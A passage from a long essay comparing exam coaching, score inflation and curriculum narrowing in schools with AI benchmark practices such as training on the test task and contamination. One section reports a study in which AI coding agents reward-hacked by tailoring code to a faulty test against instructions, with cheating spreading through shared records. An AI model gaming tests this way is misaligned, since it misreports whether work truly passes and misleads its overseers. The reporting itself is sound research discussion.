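Jennings and Bearak (2014), cited by Koretz, found that such uneven weights were not unique to New York, and that students' results improved more on content that had carried a lot of weight in previous years. One would expect this if teachers were moving time toward the topics that kept coming up. It does not prove that they were doing so to raise scores, since teachers and test writers may have agreed about which topics mattered most.

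The wording of questions could be just as predictable. Over four years, four of the five questions on New York's standard for comparing numbers in scientific notation had almost the same form. Each listed four numbers, all with a power of ten, and students had to pick the largest. Koretz points out that a teacher could coach students to pick the number with the biggest exponent and, if two tied, the one with the bigger number in front. Students could do this without knowing what an exponent is, but they would probably be stuck if they had to work out how many times larger one number was than another.

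Test writers have reasons to keep questions similar from year to year. Adapting an old question is cheaper than inventing a new one, and parents and teachers may protest when a high-stakes test surprises them. Similar questions also make results easier to compare across years. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that the features that make a test reliable when stakes are low give teachers opportunities to coach when stakes are high.

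### South Korea's official workbooks

In 2010 South Korea deliberately made part of its national examination, the CSAT, predictable. The institute that sets the exam announced that about 70% of that year's English test would use passages from workbooks published by EBS, the state educational broadcaster. The government hoped that cheap, widely available books would reduce families' spending on private tutoring.

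In *EBS workbook-based test hampers English classes*, a newspaper column, the high school English teacher Song wrote that there were eleven English workbooks, too many for most students to work through, so some memorized Korean translations of the passages instead. Song recounted a nationally broadcast program in which a well-known lecturer held up a workbook and its translation, recommended the translation, and said that reading the English was a waste of time.

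A student who recognizes a passage from its first line and remembers its Korean translation can answer a question about its main idea with very little English. This would be an extreme but legal form of coaching. Song also reported that students had become impatient with lessons taught in English and wanted teachers to translate the texts. In Song's view, tutoring companies did not lose business, because they also taught from the workbooks and sold summaries with predicted questions.

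Song was a critic of the policy and gave no figures, so the column shows that the tactic existed, but not how common it was or how much it raised scores. Comparing students' results on workbook passages with their results on new passages of the same difficulty would be a fairly easy way to measure the effect on scores.

The link later loosened. In the English test of November 2025, 25 of the 45 questions (55.6%) drew on EBS books, including 12 of the 17 listening questions and 13 of the 28 reading questions, according to Asia Business Daily's *EBS* (2025). Examiners had reworked some of the listening dialogues or borrowed only their topics. That would make memorized text less useful, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to how much a student could gain by memorizing the books.

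### The 2023 CSAT passage

Question 23 of the English test held in November 2022, for admission in 2023, used a passage from *Too Much Information* by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which had not been published in Korea. A star tutor at a large private academy had used the same passage, apart from one sentence, in a mock exam released that September. Asia Business Daily's *'Iltagangsa' Mock Exam Passage, Similar to CSAT Except One Sentence* reports that the passage was also in the review copy of an EBS workbook due out the following January. EBS removed it before publication.

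Candidates noticed at once, and around 100 of the roughly 660 objections to the examination in the first five days concerned this question. The institute that sets the CSAT declined to review it because nobody had alleged an error in the question or its answer. It also said that the two questions were different, because students had to find the wrong word in the passage on the mock exam and identify the main topic on the CSAT. This defense is weak because a student who had already studied the passage and listened to a lecture about it would find either question easier.

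In July 2023, the education ministry asked the police to investigate. It said the tutor had bought questions from four working teachers who had experience writing mock CSAT papers or EBS books. None of the four had worked on the 2023 CSAT. The shared passage alone did not prove that anyone had leaked the paper, and the ministry's allegations against the tutor and teachers were not findings of guilt.

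It is hard to say whether the students were preparing or cheating. They had bought an ordinary mock exam and had no reason to think that a passage in it would appear in the real exam. But any marks they gained from recognizing it were as inflated as marks from a stolen paper.

### GRE questions in East Asia

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a test for admission to graduate schools, mainly in the United States. In the early 2000s most people took it on a computer, in sessions held six days a week, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs it, reused questions repeatedly. Candidates in China and South Korea memorized questions during the test and posted them on websites for others to study.

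Average GRE verbal scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800, according to an ETS vice president cited in The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). The South China Morning Post also put the largest rise at 100 points. ETS looked at 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to the Associated Press's *GRE Probe Reveals Online Answers* (2002). Quantitative and analytical scores did not rise sharply. A graduate adviser at the University of Texas said that every year someone arrived from China with a high verbal score and little or no English.

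ETS should have expected this, because in 1994 the test preparation company Kaplan sent about 20 of its staff to take the new computer version, and they reconstructed parts of it from memory. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reports that ETS halted computer testing for a few weeks as a result.

A Tsinghua University graduate objected in the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes* that most people studied on their own and few had cheated. Cheating was probably more common than that, at least in China. If everyone who used the leaked questions gained 300 points, half the scale, a third of all Chinese candidates would have had to use them to raise the average by 100, and more than a third if the gains were smaller.

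Many of these candidates, however, may not have thought they were cheating. The websites mixed current questions with old ones, and working through old questions is an ordinary way to prepare for a test. It becomes a problem when the examiner plans to reuse the questions. From October 2002, ETS returned to paper tests in the affected places and planned to use each test only once, according to its press release, reproduced in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002).

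### Teaching and reallocation in AI models

Broad training is the closest match to more and better teaching. A developer gives a model more text, more varied problems or a better training method without targeting a particular benchmark. Any rise in benchmark scores then comes from the model's improvement across the domain.

Developers of language models can also reallocate when they choose the text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to use benchmarks to choose this text. The researchers score a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, train a small classifier to predict the scores of the rest, and keep the best-matching tenth of the text. Whether this is sensible curriculum planning or harmful reallocation depends on how well the benchmarks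 represent what users need, just as the value of alignment in schools depends on the standards.

Some reallocation is less deliberate. Google and Meta chose the data mix for their Gemma and Llama 3 models after testing how different mixes affected benchmark results. Choosing data this way moves the training data toward the benchmarks, even if nobody adds benchmark questions to it.

### Training on the test task

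Researchers have quite carefully measured a counterpart to coaching in language model training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data because an important benchmark is multiple-choice. The questions need not come from the benchmark itself. The researchers do not regard the practice as misconduct and doubt that anyone could stop it.

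They tested 56 models on MMLU (academic knowledge) and GSM8K (word problems). To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers were starting to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. The number θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

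The researchers then gave every model the same extra preparation, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, which erased the newer models' advantage. Rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21.

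This could have meant that newer models had memorized the benchmarks, so the team ran a further test. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage under the usual scoring method, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with the options listed and a letter to pick, newer models were well ahead. When they removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the newer models lost their lead. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain this pattern, but memorized answers would not.

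Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore coaching in Koretz's sense. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not clearly know more. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model that trains on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn mathematics, as a student surely would. Older models caught up with fairly little extra training, but the skill they gained may still be useful outside the test. The models are also several generations old, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current ones.

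Format may matter more for a language model than for a student. A student who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can usually show it in any format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked how individual facts became available during training in six question formats. A fact a model could already give in one format was often missing in another. By the point in training when the researchers expected the fact to be available in the other format, it was available in 72% of cases for multiple-choice questions but only 32% for sentence completion. Practice with a format may work partly by helping a model retrieve knowledge it already has, which would make it more like the useful kind of coaching.

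Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to training at altitude. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly suggest giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. This requires computing power and suitable training data, which may be expensive or private. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data. After this preparation, models' rankings on GSM8K agreed more closely with their rankings on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark.

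### Forms of contamination

Contamination is the counterpart of leaked questions, and it can happen without anyone intending it once a benchmark's questions are online. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts taken by AI agents, reviews several ways in which a test can find its way into training:

- The training data contains the test questions themselves, sometimes with answers.
- It contains paraphrases of them.
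- It contains other datasets that somebody built from the benchmark.
- It contains near-duplicates, for example because the training and test questions came from the same source.
- The developer queries the same test again and again and adjusts the model in response, so that information leaks through the scores alone.

Developers commonly search their training data for strings of words that match the benchmark, but this misses paraphrases. Similarly, the Korean students who memorized translated passages knew what the passages said, but a search of their study materials for the English text would have found nothing.

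*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a more thorough check to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check searches for identical passages and near-duplicates, and assesses whether two tasks mean the same thing. This kind of check can find the equivalent of question 23 in a tutor's mock exam, but it is not designed to find training on the test task, where no individual question needs to match.

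A contaminated model is in roughly the position of the students who bought that mock exam, except that a student may remember having seen a passage before, while a developer may not know what is in the trillions of words of training data.

### Exploiting the scoring rule, and whether cheating spreads

Learners can also earn marks by exploiting the way a test is scored. Koretz counts some of these tactics as coaching, such as ruling out wrong options in a multiple-choice question or writing answers to suit the details of a marking scheme. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model exploits a flaw in the grading to pass without doing the task. This is a particular risk in programming, where an automatic check decides whether the work passes.

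In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents pick up this behavior from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

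When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

One explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Another is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Both explanations are probably right. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

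The effect did not always last. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of other agents). But the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

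Models also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

It is less clear whether cheating in examinations spreads among students in the same way. Vaid cites research showing that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so, but that research was about behaviour like littering and public disorder. The GRE case shows that leaked answers can reach many candidates, but not whether the websites tempted honest students or mainly served those already looking for answers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the same doubt about a real incident in which AI agents shared exploits on a message board,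 since agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already trying to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided what each agent would see.

Another difference from an examination is that Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, whereas a student who has studied can usually earn at least some marks without cheating. Agents might be much less inclined to copy a cheat if they could solve the problem honestly.

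## Narrowing: what happens to skills the test leaves out

Narrowing is the loss or neglect of skills that a test does not reward. It differs from score inflation because a score can be accurate about everything it covers while other skills get worse. Suppose a school cuts music lessons to make room for algebra, and its students learn algebra well. Their algebra scores are not inflated, since nobody treats an algebra score as evidence about music, but the students have still lost their music lessons. Narrowing and inflation can also occur together. The student in the earlier example who learned eight tested topics also forgot two untested ones, and this narrowing added two points to the inflation.

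Untested skills do not always suffer when a school concentrates on a test. A student who spends more time on reading may get better at history too. The outcome depends on whether work on tested skills displaces or supports work on untested ones, and economists have a simple model of this.

### The two-task model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only part of the job. One of their examples was the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills that standardized tests cover.

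A small version of the model has one teacher, who spends t₁ hours a week on tested skills and t₂ hours on untested ones. The teacher likes teaching up to a point and so does some of both without a bonus. With a bonus of b for each hour of tested work, the teacher chooses the hours that maximize

b × t₁ − C, where C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k × t₁ × t₂ − m × (t₁ + t₂)

C is how burdensome the work is for the teacher, m is how much the teacher enjoys it, and k describes how the two tasks interact. If k is positive, an hour on one task makes the other more burdensome, so the tasks are substitutes. If k is negative, an hour on one makes the other easier, so they are complements. The teacher's best choice of untested work is t₂ = m − k × t₁.

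| | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 10 |
| Bonus of 3, tasks are substitutes (k = 0.5, m = 15) | 14 | 8 |
| Bonus of 3, tasks are complements (k = −0.5, m = 5) | 14 | 12 |

A given bonus increases tested work by the same amount in both cases, so we could not tell from test scores alone which case a school is in.

In this example, the model's best bonus is B₁ − k × B₂, where B₁ is the value to the school of an extra hour of tested work and B₂ is the value of an extra hour of untested work. With k = 0.5, the bonus should be zero if untested work is worth twice as much as tested work. With k = −0.5, the bonus should be larger than B₁. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also reduces the bonus when scores depend heavily on luck and teachers dislike risk.

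In an extreme case, the teacher cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. Any bonus, however small, would then move all of the teacher's time to tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured work is essential, a fixed salary is best, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They also suggest dividing the job so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. A school could have different teachers for basic skills and higher-level thinking, if the two can be taught separately.

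The model does not determine whether k is positive or negative in real schools, but two randomized experiments with teacher bonuses, in Kenya and India, give some evidence.

### Kenya: gains on the rewarded exam only

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a program that a Dutch charity ran in rural western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. The education ministry had designated 100 primary schools as particularly in need of help, and the researchers picked 50 of them at random for the program. Teachers of grades 4 to 8 could win prizes such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the school's average score in the district exams, which were almost entirely multiple-choice. The program assigned very low scores to students who missed an exam, so that teachers would not encourage weak students to stay away.

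The charity also gave students in all 100 schools its own tests, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year, these tests covered English and mathematics, and most of the questions were fill-in-the-blank.

By then, program schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the other schools on the prize formula. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.) Around two-thirds of that lead came from getting more students to sit the exams. Among students who sat them, scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher, but on the charity's own tests there was almost no difference (−0.02).

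Teachers did not come to school more often or change how they taught, but program schools held more test preparation sessions. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the program, but students did not report an increase. Students in program schools also improved more on hard multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, probably because teachers told them never to leave a multiple-choice question blank.

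In this experiment, scores on the unrewarded tests stayed about the same, and so did dropout rates. It found no harm to other learning from rewarding test scores, though people often cite it as evidence of such harm. The results fit coaching and score inflation better than narrowing.

Even the evidence of inflation is weaker than it looks. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the effects on the two sets of exams was not statistically significant. Also, only the district exams covered geography, history and religion, where the program had its largest effects. Students may have made real gains in those subjects that the charity's tests did not measure.

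### Andhra Pradesh: gains on unrewarded subjects too

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report a larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly divided a representative sample of 300 rural government primary schools into three groups of 100. In one group, teachers could earn bonuses based on their own students' progress. In another, all teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the school's average progress. The third group had no bonuses. In the first year, teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of gain in average mathematics and language scores beyond the first 5. The average bonus was meant to be about 3% of a year's pay.

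After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu, the local language. They also did better in two subjects that carried no bonus, by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies.

The researchers designed the tests to distinguish understanding from drill. About 30% of the questions were "conceptual," meaning they tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. The rest looked like textbook exercises. Students in bonus schools improved on both types by similar amounts. They also improved on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test and on questions that were not multiple-choice, so coaching cannot explain most of the gains.

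Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that students improved in science and social studies because better mathematics and especially better reading helped them learn other subjects. In support, they show that bonus schools had no remaining advantage in science or social studies after adjusting for students' progress in mathematics and Telugu.

This is plausible, but the bonus might instead have led teachers to work harder and teach every subject better, since one teacher usually taught a class all of its subjects. Students' progress in all of them would then have risen together. Students benefit under either explanation, but only the first means that learning one subject made another easier.

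### Why the two experiments may differ

| After two years, in standard deviations | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tests | 0.14 | 0.27 in mathematics, 0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded tests | −0.02 (English and mathematics, different format) | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |

The size of the rewards probably does not explain the difference. A Kenyan prize was worth about 2% to 4% of a year's salary, close to the average Indian bonus, although only 24 of the 50 Kenyan schools won one.

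Whether teachers are rewarded individually or as a group might matter more. Kenyan teachers were rewarded for their whole school's results, so each had less reason to make an effort alone. The Indian experiment used both kinds of bonus. Schools with group bonuses gained 0.15 standard deviations on the rewarded tests, almost the same as in Kenya, while schools with individual bonuses gained 0.28.

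Kenyan teachers also had easier ways to win. They could raise the school's average a good deal just by persuading more students to sit the exam, and they could teach tricks for multiple-choice questions. In India, a professional testing company wrote the questions, many of which were hard to prepare for without teaching the subject.

Slack probably helped in India, where a national study had found that a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Teachers doing so little can put more time into tested subjects without taking it from anything else. But about 20% of the Kenyan teachers were absent too, so slack allows broad gains but doesn't guarantee them. A gaokao class that already studies from morning to night has very little slack, so I would expect more narrowing there than in either experiment.

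The two results may also be more similar than they look. The margin of error for the effect on Kenya's unrewarded tests runs from about −0.14 to 0.11 standard deviations, so the true effect could have been nearly as large as the gain in Indian science. However, gains in Kenya shrank after the prizes ended, which Glewwe and colleagues take as a sign of shallow learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman reply that the effects of almost all education programs fade once the programs stop.

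### Does a test really change what happens in class?

Language teachers had long assumed that examinations determine what happens in their classrooms. In 1993, the language-testing researchers Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall pointed out that very little evidence supported this. Most earlier work had relied on what teachers said, and hardly anyone had observed lessons. Alderson and Wall proposed splitting the claim into separate hypotheses, for example that a test affects what teachers teach, how they teach it, or how they feel about it.

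Researchers studied a new English examination in Sri Lanka by observing lessons. Teachers changed some of the content to match the examination but mostly kept teaching in the same way. Later studies in other countries also tended to find that content, materials and attitudes changed more consistently than teaching methods. There is therefore quite good evidence that examinations narrow content, but weaker evidence that they force teachers to lecture and drill, because many teachers might do that anyway.

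Adding a skill to an examination may not be enough to get teachers to teach it well. The designers of China's national English test wanted it to change how schools taught the language, but it had limited success. Qi (2005), in *Stakeholders’ conflicting aims undermine the washback function of a high-stakes test*, attributes this to a conflict between the aims of the people involved.

### Spoken and written English

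English in China and South Korea is the most common example of narrowing under an entrance examination. The English section of South Korea's CSAT tests only listening and reading, so a student can get full marks without ever speaking or writing English. Practicing speaking and writing also takes time away from practicing reading questions, so in the two-task model they look like substitutes for the tested skills.

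Hwang (2003), in *The Impact of High-stakes Exams on Teachers and Students*, found that two textbooks matched the national English curriculum but that the CSAT did not represent it well. Hwang also surveyed and interviewed six teachers and 120 students at general and vocational schools, and concluded that the CSAT had a negative effect on English teaching and learning. That conclusion rests on what a small number of people reported, and the study is more than 20 years old.

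A much larger survey of Chinese students found a similar imbalance. *Asymmetry and stratification* (2025) draws on a survey of 3,105 senior high school students and interviews with 21 students and six teachers. Students thought the gaokao's English test affected their knowledge of the language most, their language skills less, and other aspects of their learning least. The survey again did not measure how well they could speak or write.

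Giving students more chances to take the test seems to have made narrowing worse in some places. *Reform of the English Component in the Gaokao* (Wang, 2022) describes a policy that lets students take the English test twice and keep the better score. Officials hoped to reduce stress and encourage practical use of the language. Most students took the test both times, and teachers had to start the final year's material a year early to prepare them for the first sitting. According to Wang, this left teachers less time to help students with speaking and listening. In an official survey, more than 90% of teachers said their workload had risen substantially, while only half saw a benefit for teaching and learning.

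Written English is a different case because the gaokao does test it. An American writing lecturer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described the results in Sixth Tone's *Why ‘Gaokao’ Students Score Full Marks for Bad English* (2017). New students wrote very long sentences full of advanced words and opened essays with memorized phrases. One student explained that sentences should be longer than necessary, but not so long that they exhausted the marker's patience. The lecturer spent the first couple of months of each course getting students to drop these habits.

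These habits seem to come more from coaching than from narrowing, since students were practicing a tested skill in the form markers preferred. Some of the damage also seems to have been easy to repair. The lecturer reports that students started to see the point of shorter sentences within a week or two, and could use them well after a few exercises.

None of this research compared the spoken or written English of students who prepared for the test with that of similar students who did not. Such a comparison would be difficult because nearly everyone on an academic track takes the same exam. The CSAT and gaokao very likely reduce the time students spend speaking English, but this research does not show how much better students would speak it without these exams.

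### Creativity

Claims about creativity are even harder to test. Hora (2016) argued in *Creativity Gap*, an opinion article for Education Week, that China's examination culture appeared to be stifling it. The article drew on conversations with translators in Qingdao, the country's relatively small number of original patents at the time, and research finding that its top gaokao scorers did not become distinguished scholars or business people.

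Patent numbers and the careers of top gaokao scorers are weak evidence. Patent numbers depend on a country's research spending, laws and industries as well as its schools. Most very able people do not become famous. To learn anything from the top scorers' careers, one would have to compare them with the careers of equally able students who had not spent years preparing for the exam.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, took a more direct measure in 2022, when it tested creative thinking among 15-year-olds. It published the results in 2024 in *Creative Minds, Creative Schools*. Students had to come up with varied and original ideas, such as different stories for the same picture, and improve on other people's ideas. Singapore came first with an average of 41 points out of 60. South Korea scored 38, well above the OECD average of 33. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan scored at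 or below the average, even though their students did much better than average in mathematics.

South Korea's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that intense examination pressure destroys creativity. The results from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan fit a milder claim, that students under such pressure do worse in creative thinking than their mathematics scores would predict. But countries differ in many ways besides their examinations, mainland China did not take part, and 15-year-olds still have about three years of preparation ahead of them. A short test of ideas may also measure little of the creativity needed to start a company or write a novel.

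### Why an AI model might narrow less than a student

AI developers face a version of the teacher's choice. If their computing power is fixed, training a model on more computer code means training it on less of something else. In this respect, skills in a model are substitutes, as they are for a student with a fixed number of hours, although a developer can buy more computing power.

But skills in a model could also be complements, because a model uses many of the same parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, for different tasks. Training adjusts these parameters so that the model forms useful internal patterns, or representations. A model that learns to track a changing variable in a program might use the same representation to track who has the money in a detective story. Practice on code would then improve reading, even though the training didn't target reading.

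Shared parameters can also do harm, because changing a parameter to suit one task may worsen performance on any other task that depends on it. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting" when the loss is severe. Shared representations can therefore make k positive or negative, and finding out which requires experiments.

### Do benchmark scores move together?

Researchers have not found that models strong in one area tend to be weak in others, which one might expect if skills in models were mostly substitutes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed scores from many publicly available models on a set of common benchmarks. The single combination of scores that best captured the differences between models accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three such combinations accounted for about 97%.

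Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) put more weight on the differences between skills. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, they examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) described the results better than one. The two studies are compatible, because distinct abilities can still be strongly correlated, as they are in people.

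Neither study shows that training a model on one skill improves another. Larger models with more training tend to do better on everything, which would produce a strong general factor even if no skill helped any other. Similarly, children in wealthy school districts tend to do well in both chemistry and French, but this doesn't show that chemistry lessons improve their French.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) also found one dominant factor. Burnham noted that it could arise because skills generalize very well or because developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once. If developers are doing that, a skill that no popular benchmark covers could fall behind without affecting the correlations. A second, smaller factor distinguished models that were good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham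 named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which fit that description at the time.

### Does training on code and mathematics help with other tasks?

Experiments that change the training and then test other skills give a better answer. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained language models with and without computer code in their pretraining data. Code complemented text in this experiment, improving the models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and their world knowledge by up to 4.2% relative to training on text alone.

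*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, reports more mixed results. The researchers tried both replacing ordinary text with code, which kept the total amount of data fixed, and adding code to a fixed amount of ordinary text. More code helped with mathematics and tasks that required structured output, but it could hurt performance on tasks involving grammar or real-world knowledge. Both teams used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the size of these effects may have changed.

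For mathematics, the training method seems to matter as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere.

The team then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), while others attempted the problems themselves and received a reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved on tasks outside mathematics, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations much more, probably because the model had to copy someone else's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning built on answers it could already produce.

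The experiment is weak grounds for comparing students who memorize model answers with students who solve problems for themselves. It used a single base model and one type of training data, and students do not usually lose unrelated skills, such as reading, by copying out proofs.

### Repairing losses, and abilities that remain uneven

Developers can sometimes undo narrowing with little effort. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in ways that people preferred, the model got worse at several standard language tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, found that mixing some of the original training data back in removed much of the loss. Schools can do something similar by reviewing old material, but every hour of review leaves a student one hour less to prepare for the exam. Developers can only repair a loss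 they notice, so they need tests of skills they are not trying to improve.

Models' abilities still differ across subjects and formats. In the informal CSAT test described earlier, for example, the free version of ChatGPT did much better in English than in mathematics. That alone does not show narrowing, because the mathematics questions may have been harder for it. Showing narrowing would require evidence that an earlier version did better in mathematics, or that the same model would have done better with different training.

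Differences between formats are harder to reconcile with the idea that models share what they learn across tasks. The research on question formats showed that a model may give a fact when answering a question but not when completing a sentence. If a single fact does not always carry over between formats, developers cannot assume that a whole skill will carry over from a benchmark to a customer's work.

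## Effort: what examinations make students learn, and what remains afterwards

Preparing for an examination can inflate scores and crowd out untested skills, but it also makes students work, and they learn from much of that work. Supporters of examinations believe this benefit outweighs the harms. Their best evidence comes from comparing school systems with and without a common examination at the end of secondary school.

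### Exit examinations and achievement

Economists call such a test a central exit examination. A central authority writes it, the questions follow the school curriculum, nearly all students take it, and the result has consequences for them. The American SAT does not qualify because it covers little of what students study at school. *Central Exams and Adult Skills* (Leschnig, Schwerdt and Zigova, 2021) includes the Korean CSAT because many students take it even if they don't plan to go to university.

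Bishop's 2005 review, *High School Exit Examinations*, reports that on international tests, after adjusting for national income and for being in East Asia, 13-year-olds in countries with exit examinations were 1.3 American grade levels ahead of those elsewhere in science and 1.0 ahead in mathematics. In reading, 14-year-olds were about one grade level ahead. Students in Canadian provinces with exit examinations were half a grade level ahead of similar students in other provinces. The international tests carried no stakes for students, so they served as audit tests, and score inflation on the exit examinations cannot explain the lead.

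Not every examination had this effect. In American states where the only test students had to pass for a diploma was one of basic skills, achievement was less than a tenth of a grade level higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bishop argues that almost everybody can pass such a test after a few attempts, so most students have no reason to work harder for it. An examination that awards a range of grades gives both strong and weak students something to gain from working harder.

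Countries with exit examinations may also differ from others in how much families value schooling. IZA World of Labor's *Central exit exams improve student outcomes*, a review by the economist Ludger Woessmann, describes several ways to deal with this problem, of which perhaps the cleanest uses German states that had a central examination in mathematics but not in science. If students in those states did better only because their families cared more about school, their lead should have been just as large in science. It was larger in mathematics, by about 0.13 standard deviations, according to Leschnig and colleagues. Comparisons between countries give 0.2 to 0.4, but the German figure may be too low because students who are better at mathematics may also find science easier.

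In *Testing*, Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann looked instead at changes over time in 59 countries, using six rounds of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Achievement tended to improve in countries that increased their use of standardized tests to compare schools or students.

It is less clear how exit examinations produce these gains. Bishop reports that schools in exit-examination systems spent more hours on mathematics and science, built better laboratories and more often hired teachers who had majored in their subject. The Canadian and international studies disagreed about homework. More direct evidence about effort comes from a reform that changed how a school system calculated grade averages. Leschnig and colleagues cite Hvidman and Sievertsen (2019), who found that students whose averages the reform had lowered worked harder in later years to make up the loss.

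Bishop found that students in exit-examination systems were less likely to say that memorization was the way to learn, and that Canadian students in provinces with these examinations enjoyed the subject as much as others and read more for fun. This was contrary to what critics had predicted, which was that examinations would encourage memorization and kill interest in the subject. The German evidence is less favorable. Woessmann cites one study in which students with central examinations did better in mathematics but enjoyed it less. In another, the examinations raised knowledge of the curriculum but not mathematical literacy, the ability to apply mathematics to real-world problems.

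To find out whether the benefit lasts, Leschnig and colleagues used an OECD survey of the skills of people aged 16 to 65. They collected the examination history of 30 countries and compared people who left school before and after their country changed its system, allowing for each country's trend. Central examinations raised adult skills by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The examinations had no detectable effect on earnings.

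Leschnig and colleagues suggest that the benefit partly fades after school. Or the effect on students may never have been as large as it looked, since many estimates of it compare different places instead of the same place over time. Even so, a small gain in skill seems to have lasted for years after the examination, which would be surprising if students had learned only how to take tests.

### What taking a test does to memory

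Students can also learn from taking practice tests. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, asked 120 university students to learn two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Students read one passage twice. They read the other once and then wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. The table shows how much they recalled on a final test.

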